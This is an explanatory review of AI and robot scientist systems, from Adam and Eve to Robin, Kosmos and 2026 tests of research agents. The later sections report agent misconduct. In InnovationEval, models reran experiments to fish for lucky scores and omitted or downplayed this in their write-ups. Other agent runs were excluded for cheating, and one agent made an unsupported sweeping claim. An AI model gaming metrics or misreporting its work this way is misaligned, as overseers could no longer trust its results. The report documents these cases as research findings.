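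Growth is indirect evidence of what a gene does, so the team purified the proteins from the three lysine genes and tested them in the laboratory. The results supported all three hypotheses, although the team called one only probable. A public database already listed one of the three genes as coding for this enzyme, so by the count above only two of the twelve new results had this more direct support.

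Adam's hypothesis that a gene called BCY1 codes for glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine, was probably wrong. All 11 substances that Adam tried affected the mutant's growth as predicted. But biologists had good evidence that BCY1 helps regulate other enzymes, which could also explain the growth pattern. Adam could not test for this because its model did not include regulation. The gene may do both jobs, but repeating the growth experiments could not show whether it does.

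### The people behind Adam

Adam could run simple cycles of experiments by itself only after years of human work. Oliver and a colleague, Pınar Pir, helped build the model of metabolism, chose the growth conditions and investigated why human scientists had missed the genes (University of Cambridge, 2009). The company Caliper Life Sciences built the robot and wrote the software that controlled its instruments. The Aberystwyth team then had to deal with contamination, humidity, wells that dried out and robot grippers that pressed too hard or too softly (Aberystwyth University, *The Robot Scientist*). Adam could run unattended for a few days, but its builders advised keeping a technician nearby.

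The hardware cost about £450,000, and Caliper sold it at a loss for the publicity. Sparkes and colleagues did not consider the robots cost-effective compared with human scientists, but they expected prices to fall. A group that wanted to repeat The AI Scientist's work could rent processors instead.

### Eve and the move to drug discovery

King's next robot, Eve, went into service in early 2009 to look for possible drugs. A standard drug screen tests every compound in a collection. Eve was designed to start the same way, but to stop once it had found enough promising compounds and retest those at several concentrations. It would then use machine learning to relate the compounds' structures to their effects, predict which others might work, test them and update its predictions. The robot could test more than 10,000 compounds a day, and its first collection had 14,400. The team planned to use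 yeast with fluorescent proteins for most tests, so that instruments could measure the results as brightness.

Eve's subject again matched its builders' experience. In the 1990s, long before Eve, King published research on predicting the effects of chemicals from their structure.

Eve's best-known result concerns triclosan, an antimicrobial ingredient in some toothpastes. *Genesis* (2024), a later paper from King's group, reports that triclosan blocks an enzyme called DHFR in malaria parasites, including versions that resist existing drugs. The paper also reports that Eve's way of choosing compounds was better than standard screening, but the evidence comes from an economic model.

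*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes Adam as organised around competing explanations and Eve around efficient search. King told Robohub that Eve "optimises a process, rather than doing pure science". He also considers drug design easier to automate than materials science, because robots handle liquids more easily than solids. So even among laboratory sciences, the physical form of the experiment affects which problems people automate.

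### Coscientist, a chemistry agent from 2023

Chemists and chemical engineers at Carnegie Mellon University built Coscientist with a colleague from Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs a robotic laboratory for outside customers. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues described it in *Nature* in December 2023. Coscientist used OpenAI's GPT-4 to search the web, read instrument manuals, run code and send commands to laboratory equipment.

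In the main test, the team supplied a plate of chemicals and asked for the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, two standard reactions for joining carbon-based molecules. Coscientist looked up the reactions, chose suitable ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for a robot that dispenses liquids. The program first used an incorrect command for the heating module, and Coscientist corrected it after consulting the manual. Chemical analysis showed that both reactions had produced the intended molecules. People moved the plates by hand, as they had for the 2004 yeast robot.

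Coscientist also searched for the conditions that gave a reaction its highest yield. The team tested this on published datasets of yields that other chemists had already measured. When Coscientist chose a set of conditions, the software looked up the yield, so the experiment took place entirely on a computer. Even chemists with access to a laboratory used computational experiments when they wanted many rounds of feedback.

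### The same kind of problem in different fields

In each field, the builders chose a problem where a machine could repeat the experiments, software could read the information, and an instrument or program could measure the result.

| System | Builders | Problem | Information for the software | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Computer scientists and yeast geneticists | Which genes code for which enzymes | Logical model and gene database | Density of yeast cultures |
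| Eve | King's group and biologists | Which compounds act on a drug target | Chemical structures | Brightness of fluorescent proteins |
| Coscientist | Chemists and chemical engineers | Running and improving known reactions | Chemical names, manuals and past results | Chemical analysis or yield |
| The AI Scientist | Machine learning researchers | Changing small training programs | Template code | Error and similar metrics |

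The builders' expertise can therefore explain which field they chose, while ease explains which problem they chose within it. King's group worked on yeast because they knew it, but began with eight genes that gave a clear answer. The chemists picked reactions that other chemists had used for decades. The AI Scientist's developers likewise avoided large models and started from small public programs.

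The data-to-paper system is a useful test of this account because Ifargan and colleagues worked in a biology laboratory, at the Technion in Israel, but used public survey and Twitter data for their two main tests. These datasets were ready for software to analyse, whereas new biology experiments would have required a laboratory. Ease also seems to have influenced the choice of field here.

There are too few systems to tell how much each factor mattered, and all of them worked well enough to publish. Groups that tried to automate messier problems may have failed and published nothing. The successful projects would then look alike even if their builders had never deliberately looked for an easy problem.

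### Other possible motives

Some AI researchers had wanted to automate their own field long before language models could write code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis proposed programs that learn to improve the way they learn. In 2019, Jeff Clune argued for "AI-generating algorithms", which would discover the components of an advanced AI system so that people wouldn't have to design them. Clune later helped lead The AI Scientist at the University of British Columbia. David Ha of Sakana AI, another author, had published research with Schmidhuber in 2018.

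These publications document a long-standing interest in AI that improves AI, but they do not show that this interest determined the subject of The AI Scientist. The developers said they chose machine learning because its experiments run on computers. If that interest also mattered, they might have chosen machine learning even if its experiments had been slower and more expensive. Their choice would be weaker evidence, in that case, that machine learning was the easiest science to automate.

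Access to processors is another inferred motive, but a less convincing one, because The AI Scientist needed so little processor time that a chemistry or biology department could easily have paid for it. Still, machine learning groups usually have processors and know how to use them, which makes machine learning a convenient place to start.

The developers also found a machine learning workshop willing to review AI-written papers. But the workshop took place in 2025, after the first version of the system came out, so it cannot explain the original choice of subject. It may have given the team a reason to stay with machine learning for the second version, since testing in another field would have meant finding organisers there willing to do the same.

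## Which parts of biology did later agent systems automate?

When researchers applied agent systems to biology in 2025, the systems mostly automated the work done on a computer: reading papers, proposing hypotheses and analysing data. People usually did the laboratory work. Researchers call this arrangement lab-in-the-loop because the software plans an experiment, people carry it out, and the software then analyses the results.

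### How Robin chose what to test

Robin, FutureHouse's system for finding new uses for existing drugs, combines three agents (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025). Crow writes short summaries of the scientific literature, Falcon writes long ones, and Finch analyses data by writing and running code. The team posted a preprint in May 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in May 2026.

A person gives Robin the name of a disease. The team chose dry age-related macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina and has few treatments. Robin then went through these steps:

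1. It wrote general questions about the disease, and the literature search drew on 151 papers to answer them.
2. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, and Crow wrote a report on a laboratory test for each.
3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the reports in pairs to find the best one.
4. Crow reviewed about 400 papers related to the winning mechanism, and Robin proposed 30 drugs.
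5. Falcon wrote a report on each drug, and Claude ranked the drugs in the same way.

The winning mechanism was phagocytosis, the process by which cells swallow and break down material. A layer of cells behind the retina uses it to clear away debris, but does so less well in people with the disease. Robin proposed looking for drugs that would make these cells swallow more.

To turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking, the software gives each candidate a strength, s, and assumes that

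P(A beats B) = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

A candidate with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. The software finds the strengths that best fit the verdicts. Ten mechanisms make only 45 pairs, so Claude could judge them all. For the thirty drugs, it judged a random 300 of the 435 pairs.

Experts compared some of Robin's drug proposals, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used their choices to write the prompt Claude followed when ranking the drugs. On average, 7.25 of Claude's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. Claude repeated its verdict on the same pair 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. But agreement with experts doesn't show that a drug works, which has to be tested by experiment.

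The developers also prompted the models to favour drugs that the laboratory could buy and simple tests with a quick, direct measurement. They were therefore steering Robin towards the biology experiments that most resemble machine learning ones.

### Two rounds of drug tests

People ran every experiment. They grew a standard line of human retinal cells until the cells covered the bottom of each well, then let them mature for seven more days. They added a drug, waited an hour, added beads and waited three more hours. The beads glow in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed, so cells that swallow more beads glow brighter.

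Robin had suggested using labelled fragments of the retina's light-sensing cells, which are closer to what the tested cells swallow in the eye. The team used beads instead because they were available. A drug that helps cells swallow beads may not help them clear the debris involved in the disease.

Ghareeb and colleagues write that they tested the top five candidates in the first round, but FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives the number as ten, which fits the preprint's full list of 21 compounds better. Finch's analysis picked out Y-27632, which blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Earlier experiments had shown that Y-27632 could restore phagocytosis in retinal cells, so this result mainly confirmed that Robin had read the literature well.

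Robin then recommended RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is, to learn what else the drug did to the cells. People repeated the experiment with Y-27632, sequenced the samples and matched the fragments to the human genome. Finch compared the treated and untreated cells and found that a gene called *ABCA1* was three times as active with the drug. The gene's protein moves fats out of cells, and related genes play a part in macular degeneration. The result is a clue to how the drug might help, but *ABCA1* might respond to anything that makes cells swallow more. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes a later experiment in which ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, also increased the gene's activity.

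In the second round, Robin used the earlier results to propose more drugs, and the team tested ten. One of them, ripasudil, outperformed Y-27632. Doctors in Japan already use ripasudil to treat glaucoma, another eye disease, which would make it easier to develop as a treatment.

The team compared ripasudil at 100 micromolar with Y-27632 at 20 micromolar, the highest suitable concentration they could find in the literature for each drug. Ripasudil's better result could therefore come from the higher dose, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need several doses and longer treatment. The second round's clear result was another drug from the family that the first round had already identified.

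### Why two analyses of the same cells disagreed

According to Finch, ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with cells given only the solvent. A person who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase.

The data came from a flow cytometer, an instrument that passes cells through laser beams one at a time. For each particle it records how much light the particle scatters, which depends on its size and internal structure, and how brightly it glows. Some of the particles are debris, dead cells or clumps. The analyst has to exclude these by drawing boundaries on plots of the measurements, a step called gating, and then calculates

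fold change = average brightness with the drug ÷ average brightness without it

There is no single correct place to draw the boundaries, and the result can depend heavily on the choice. Suppose a narrow gate keeps only cells whose average brightness rises from 10 to 75 with the drug, a 7.5-fold increase. A wider gate also lets in an equal number of particles whose brightness is 77 with or without the drug. With the same measurements, the average now rises from 43.5 to 76, only a 1.75-fold increase.

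These numbers are invented, and Ghareeb and colleagues do not explain the actual gap in their main text. They do mention that only the human analysis subtracted background light, measured using cells without beads. This probably isn't why the human figure was smaller, because they found very little background light, and subtracting it usually makes a fold change larger.

Finch's results also vary between runs on the same data, so Robin can start ten separate analyses and combine them. In the RNA work, more than half of the runs agreed on the main genes. Combining runs reduces random variation, but if most runs draw a boundary in the same wrong place, the combined result will be wrong too.

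The figure in the *Nature* version is much closer to the one from the human analysis. The trade report *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) gives it as 1.89-fold but doesn't specify who did the analysis. Both analyses in the preprint showed an increase, so there is reasonably good evidence that ripasudil had some effect on these cells, but the 7.5-fold figure is best ignored.

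Here, unlike in machine learning, the agent had to make a judgement before there was a number to compare. The AI Scientist's metrics could be misleading, but the program always computed the same error from the same predictions.

### How FutureHouse's claims changed

In the 2025 preprint, Ghareeb and colleagues wrote that Robin was the first multi-agent system capable of "fully automating the key intellectual steps" of science. They also called the approach semi-autonomous because people did the experiments. Rodriques and colleagues went further in the announcement, calling the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven".

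People made more of the intellectual decisions than this suggests. Besides choosing the disease and replacing Robin's test material, they turned its outlines into working laboratory protocols and settled the doses. They also told Finch which kind of analysis to run, and Ghareeb and colleagues write that Finch relied heavily on expert-written prompts. Robin made the main figures, with some reformatting by people. Human scientists wrote the manuscript, FutureHouse's Andrew White told Tran in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*.

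Robin also had less control over its work than the word "agent" implies. In the original version, a language model chose which tool to call next. It almost always called the tools in the same order, so the developers replaced those choices with a fixed sequence.

FutureHouse described the *Nature* version more cautiously. In a May 2026 update to the announcement, Rodriques and colleagues call Robin the first multi-agent system "for biological discovery" to integrate hypotheses, experimental strategy, data analysis and follow-up in one workflow. This narrower claim is about connecting the stages, and it no longer includes the word "fully". The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), describes the system as a way to assist researchers, with a scientist always in the loop. The paper's title still refers to "automating scientific discovery".

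The newer version strengthens the evidence with tests on cells from human donors. It also adds a second candidate, KL001, which may increase phagocytosis by affecting the cells' daily rhythm. Neither drug has been through the animal studies and clinical trials needed to show that it helps patients with this disease.

The originality of the ripasudil idea is also debatable. Other researchers had already discussed ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration, and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Tran that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed these drugs for the dry form of the disease. In a commentary in *Nature*, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine pointed out that Robin's successful hypotheses mostly recombined published facts. Recombining facts can still be useful, because nobody can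 read all the relevant papers.

According to an estimate in the *Nature* paper, Robin cut the intellectual work of one discovery cycle, including reading and analysis, from between 872 and 937 hours to less than two. That would save a person about five months of full-time work. The cells still need more than a week of growth before each test, so laboratory work takes up nearly all of the remaining time.

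### Co-Scientist: hypotheses for others to test

Google's Co-Scientist, published in *Nature* on the same day as Robin, covers fewer stages of research. A researcher gives it a goal, and agents built on the Gemini language model produce a ranked list of hypotheses and a research proposal.

In Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), one agent proposes hypotheses, another groups similar ones to keep the search varied, and a third criticises them as a peer reviewer would. A ranking agent then sets up debates between pairs of hypotheses and scores them with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, so beating a highly rated hypothesis earns more points than beating a weak one. Another agent improves or combines the top-ranked hypotheses, which are then debated again, and a final agent writes the proposal. Most of the computing time goes to checking the hypotheses against literature and data.

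The tournament resembles Robin's, and has the same limitation. A hypothesis can win every debate and still fail in the laboratory.

In one test, the researchers asked Co-Scientist for drugs that could be repurposed for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. It suggested KIRA6, a compound that nobody had tested against this cancer. In lab tests, which are still a long way from showing that a compound works as a treatment, KIRA6 killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy control cells. Thakur reports that the effect varied a good deal between four types of leukaemia cell, with one much more sensitive than two of the others.

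A separate 2025 study tested 25 drugs for liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue after long-term injury. The researchers used organoids, small three-dimensional clusters of human cells that reproduce some features of an organ. Co-Scientist had recommended three drugs that affect gene regulation, and two of them significantly reduced the signs of scarring.

Accounts differ on whether Co-Scientist interprets experiments. Nature Asia says that both Co-Scientist and Robin can. But in Google DeepMind's description, Co-Scientist's work ends with a proposal for a scientist to review, and *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) says that the earlier version of Co-Scientist neither performed nor analysed experiments. In the leukaemia and liver studies, researchers chose which suggestions to test and did the laboratory work.

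### Kosmos: analysing data that people had collected

Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, whose team includes several of Robin's developers. It starts after the laboratory work is done. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad research objective, and it then works for up to 12 hours without help.

In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten data analysis and literature search tasks in parallel. It summarises the results in a shared record, which the developers call a world model, and uses it to choose the next tasks. Without such a record, agents tend to lose track of long projects. An average run involves 166 data analyses, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

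Mitchener and colleagues measured the accuracy of these reports by asking scientists to check 102 statements from three of them. The scientists checked each statement by redoing the analysis or searching the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
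| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least reliable at interpretation, which is usually the purpose of an analysis. The sample included only 19 interpretive statements, so the true accuracy for such statements could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Even at the top of that range, Kosmos's conclusions would need checking before anyone relied on them.

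The developers also estimated how much work a run replaces. If a scientist needs 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, an average run represents

(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) ÷ 174 ≈ 4.1 months

with 174 working hours in a month. Research groups that had collaborated on the project gave a higher average of 6.1 months. The calculation measures how much Kosmos did, which may be more than the problem required. A specialist who already knows the field would hardly read 1,500 papers in full to analyse one dataset.

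Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries by Kosmos, three of which reproduce findings that people had already made. One of the three used data from an experiment on 17 mice. Researchers had activated particular brain cells to cool some of the mice, which protects the brain from injury, and then measured hundreds of chemicals in their brains. Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were saving energy by recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The researchers had already reached the same conclusion but had not published it when Kosmos ran.

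Kosmos also tried to rule out the possibility that the brains were making these building blocks from scratch. It could not, because the data recorded only the amount of each chemical at one moment, not how quickly the brain was making it. A new experiment could have measured that rate, but Kosmos could only work with the data it had. The data-to-paper system of 2024 had the same restriction.

Kosmos worked on solar cells as well as several areas of biology and medicine. It could cover this range partly because people had already compiled datasets on each subject. An agent that writes analysis code can treat tables of brain chemicals and solar cell measurements similarly, even though very different laboratories produced them.

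### Eve with language models

In 2026, Ross King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden described a system that did much of its own laboratory work. It combined language models with Eve, the group's drug-discovery robot, and studied yeast, as Adam had. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) used it to test how nutrients change yeast's resistance to harmful substances.

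The team generated its 1,933 hypotheses without a language model. It built a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast, and software searched it for logical patterns, such as a set of strains that are all sensitive to lithium. A statistical model then linked the patterns to published measurements of amino acids in 4,678 yeast strains, each lacking one gene. For example, if lithium-sensitive strains tended to contain little arginine, the software proposed that extra arginine would protect yeast from lithium.

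OpenAI's GPT-4o designed experiments to test the selected hypotheses. One agent wrote several plans, a second chose the best, and a third converted it into a file that other software could check and translate into robot instructions. If the file failed the checks, the agent tried again up to three times. A person reviewed each plan for safety.

The robots mixed the ingredients, grew the yeast for 20 hours and measured its density throughout. They then prepared the cells for a mass spectrometer, which measured the chemicals inside them. To see whether a nutrient changed the effect of a harmful substance, the software fitted a model that in simplified form is

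log(growth) = a + b × S + c × N + d × (S × N)

S is 1 if the harmful substance is present and 0 if not, and N is the concentration of the nutrient. The coefficients b and c measure the effects of the substance and the nutrient on their own. The hypothesis is about d, the extra effect when both are present. Each experiment also included a different amino acid that should not have had the same effect.

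Caffeine and arginine gave the clearest result. Caffeine alone cut growth by 53.4%, and arginine alone had little effect. When caffeine was present, each millimole of arginine per litre reduced growth by a further 19.0%, as the software had predicted. The yeast had also taken up the arginine, and the comparison amino acid had a smaller effect.

This was the only one of nine hypotheses to pass all three checks. In two others, resistance changed in the predicted direction, but the nutrient did not build up in the cells as expected. Tests of the rest showed no clear effect or the opposite of the predicted one. Lysine, for instance, was predicted to make yeast more vulnerable to high concentrations of sugar but protected it instead.

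One of the two partial successes came from a second cycle. The software analysed the chemicals in yeast exposed to formic acid to find those associated with better growth. It chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked chemical the laboratory had in stock, and a new experiment showed that it partly protected the yeast. The effect was modest, at 7% per millimole per litre, and aminoadipate is itself toxic to yeast.

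The ninth hypothesis, about proline and formic acid, needed no new experiment because the software found that an earlier one had already tested this combination as a comparison. The stored results did not support the hypothesis, so the robots could move on. For this one question, the system got an answer about as quickly as it would have from a computational experiment.

The university's news release, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), makes the system sound more independent than it was. Brunnsåker and colleagues state that "the workflow is not fully automated". People prepared stock solutions and reference samples, occasionally carried plates between machines, and transferred files to computers that were not on the network. The team expects better robotics and software to take over most of these jobs.

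The team also limited its questions to effects that its laboratory could produce and measure, much as a template limited The AI Scientist to changes in one small program. The robots could test many combinations of nutrients and chemicals, but a question about mouse brains or retinal cells would have required a different laboratory.

### Who did each stage

In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King separates agentic systems, which can do research entirely on a computer, from self-driving laboratories, which choose and run physical experiments. Robin, Co-Scientist and Kosmos are agentic systems, and the Chalmers system combines the two kinds.

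Language-model agents first automated the digital stages of biology. Robots had run physical experiments much earlier, in Adam and the original Eve, and did so again when GPT-5 directed Ginkgo's laboratory. In each case, people had first set up the machines for a particular kind of experiment. Robin's developers connected three existing agents and submitted a paper within two and a half months, but they still had to grow the cells themselves.

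The table compares the systems by stage. For The AI Scientist, the "Physical work" column refers to training runs, which took place entirely on a computer.

| System | Idea | Plan | Physical work | Analysis | Write-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Software, in a field people chose | Software | None; software ran the experiments | Software | Software |
| Robin | Software, for a disease people chose | Software outlined it; people adapted it | People | Software, with prompts and some data preparation by people | People; software made the main figures |
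| Co-Scientist | Software, for a goal people set | Software proposed; people selected | People | People | Software wrote proposals; people wrote the papers |
| Kosmos | Software, for an objective people set | Software planned the analyses | People, beforehand | Software | Software wrote reports; people wrote the paper |
| Chalmers system with Eve | Software, within limits people set | Software, with a safety review by people | Mostly robots, with help from people | Software | Software wrote summaries; people wrote the paper |

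## Does the early start show that machine learning research is easier to automate?

In the comparison above, only The AI Scientist's software did every stage from the idea to the write-up. One could argue from this that machine learning must be the easiest kind of research to automate, because builders in every field could use the same language models and the first complete system appeared in machine learning.

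"Easier to automate" could mean that software can cover more of the steps, or that it gets valid results more often, or important ones more often. The early start is good evidence about how many steps software can cover. Tests that researchers ran in 2026, with much stronger models than the first AI Scientist had, are better evidence about how often the results are valid or important.

### Which fields are ahead

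*AutoResearch AI*, the May 2026 survey, puts the computational and formal sciences ahead in automating research because software can read their materials, rerun their experiments and check their results with few resources. It puts laboratory biology, chemistry, medicine and the social sciences behind, and lists four obstacles there: physical experiments, long waits for results, many different kinds of evidence, and the need for someone to take responsibility for the conclusions.

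This ordering comes from a review of published systems, so it partly reflects what people chose to build. The lead is also narrower than it sounds, because people still have to verify the work of even the computational systems. Software is good at searching, drafting and coding, but much weaker at validating results and rejecting bad directions. According to the survey, how autonomous a system can be depends on conditions in its field. On that view, The AI Scientist's early success is stronger evidence of favourable conditions in machine learning than of a general ability to do science.

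In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) explain why conditions in biology are less favourable. Each test is slow and expensive and, like Robin's bead test, measures only part of what researchers want to know. In mathematics and program search (looking for programs that score well on an automatic test), checking a candidate costs almost nothing. Methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

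This is a good argument that biology is harder to automate, but it doesn't show that machine learning is the easiest field. If only ease of checking mattered, mathematics would be easier, because a training run takes more computation than checking a proof, its result varies by chance, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

Some biological research is also easy to check. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) gave a team of agents 24 biomedical problems, each with data and a metric, such as predicting whether a compound blocks a protein or classifying medical images. Some agents proposed changes to a model, others criticised the proposals before any computing time was used on them, and others trained the models. On average, the results ranked above 74.4% of the entries on public leaderboards. One method the agents found for predicting the effects of protein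 mutations also raised the average correlation with laboratory measurements from 0.657 to 0.700 across a wider collection of 217 datasets.

As with Kosmos, people had already done the laboratory work. The main divide therefore seems to be between computational and physical research, not between machine learning and biology.

### Two tests of open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on machine learning questions that had no score to improve. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked some of the paper's authors to grade the result as conference reviewers. The agent could not have seen the answer in training or found it online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

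They used two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models can take on and how to control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data no longer resemble the training data. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for language model fees, additional credit for processor time, and internet access.

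The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The team had to fix one bug in the surrounding software, and later gave the agents an extra day and asked them to make their writing clearer. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues report that the personas paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality but only 2 for quality and 1 for clarity. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

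The agents ran into trouble when they tested those ideas. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts cannot rule out every other approach.

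Criticism did not lead the agents to correct course. They had other AI reviewers read their drafts, and their own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Its reviews included many of the human graders' objections, mixed in with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both agents finished with more than half of their language model budget unspent.

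Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers, and the agents dropped attractive claims when new results contradicted them. The agents' numbers could be reproduced, but their tests were too weak to support the conclusions.

The team repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program. It found better data but also ran weak experiments and produced nothing new. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days.

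This is a small study, with two questions and five runs, two of which were early trials. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approaches. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not just report failure, which may have led one of them to make its sweeping negative claim. But the graders objected mainly to basic choices of data and reasoning, and a preference for another method does not easily explain those objections.

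The other test, InnovationEval, did have a clear score. Owen and Bye (2026) describe it in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. The test measured their methods against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and could not use the internet. Each had 3,000 processor-hours, roughly 1,500 times what The AI Scientist used per idea.

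On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. But the method slowed training, and when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its own reruns out entirely. A person would therefore have to check all of the work, including the parts with a metric.

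Newer models did better but still fell short of the original result, even though their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of SDPO, apparently from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Knowing the idea was not enough to match the result, so the difficulty went beyond coming up with ideas.

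One method is a narrow basis for judging a field, and Fable 5 may not have been a fair test. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. It could still do some work of this kind. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, it set a speed record for training a network to 94% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

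### Two tests with better results

Agents did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Their task was to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The team chose these problems partly because public benchmarks already measured them.

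Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and its colleagues' results, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the small model on one processor, and received its scores. It then tried again. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

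If a model answers honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% after, it has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, so the share is one half. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares on three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only one benchmark. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

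For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over in this way, so the result depended on how well people had designed the scoring.

The team also collected ideas for seven of the ten behaviours from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but never saw a result or had a chance to revise it. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as evidence for dividing the work,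 with people choosing the benchmarks, agents finding promising methods, and people refining them.

The team excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating, including some in which an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested research taste, a skill closer to scientific judgement. They define it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but their test measures only the last two. One model, the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but never writes the code. Another, the Coder, carries out the experiments. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming ability don't affect the comparison.

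The test has eight unpublished machine learning tasks, each with a numerical score. A Researcher has up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, spread over at most 120 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits and with the same Coder, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt on each became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed

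for the same score, namely the lower of the two final scores. If the expert reaches a score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it would typically match 40 hours of an expert's experiments in about 17 hours. Its runs cost about one thirtieth as much as the experts'. The multiplier is a rough estimate because there were only eight tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

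The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months across both periods. The speed at which models reach a given result is therefore now improving much faster than their final results.

### Does clear scoring explain the difference?

| Test | Task | Feedback during the work | Standard | Result |
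|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Correct a known behaviour | Benchmark scores | One-shot ideas from researchers | Agents better on all seven behaviours compared |
| TasteVal | Design and interpret experiments on a given problem | Validation score | Best expert attempt | Opus 5.5 2.3 times as efficient |
| InnovationEval | Invent a training method | Performance scores | A published method | At most 15% of its gain, after adjusting for training time |
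| Shadow evaluations | Answer a research question | AI reviews and the agent's own judgement | A leading conference | Both papers rejected |

Clear scoring explains part of this pattern. With a score, an agent can try a change, keep it if the score improves and otherwise undo it. In the shadow evaluations, a failed experiment could mean that the idea was wrong or that the test was too weak, and the agents often decided which too soon.

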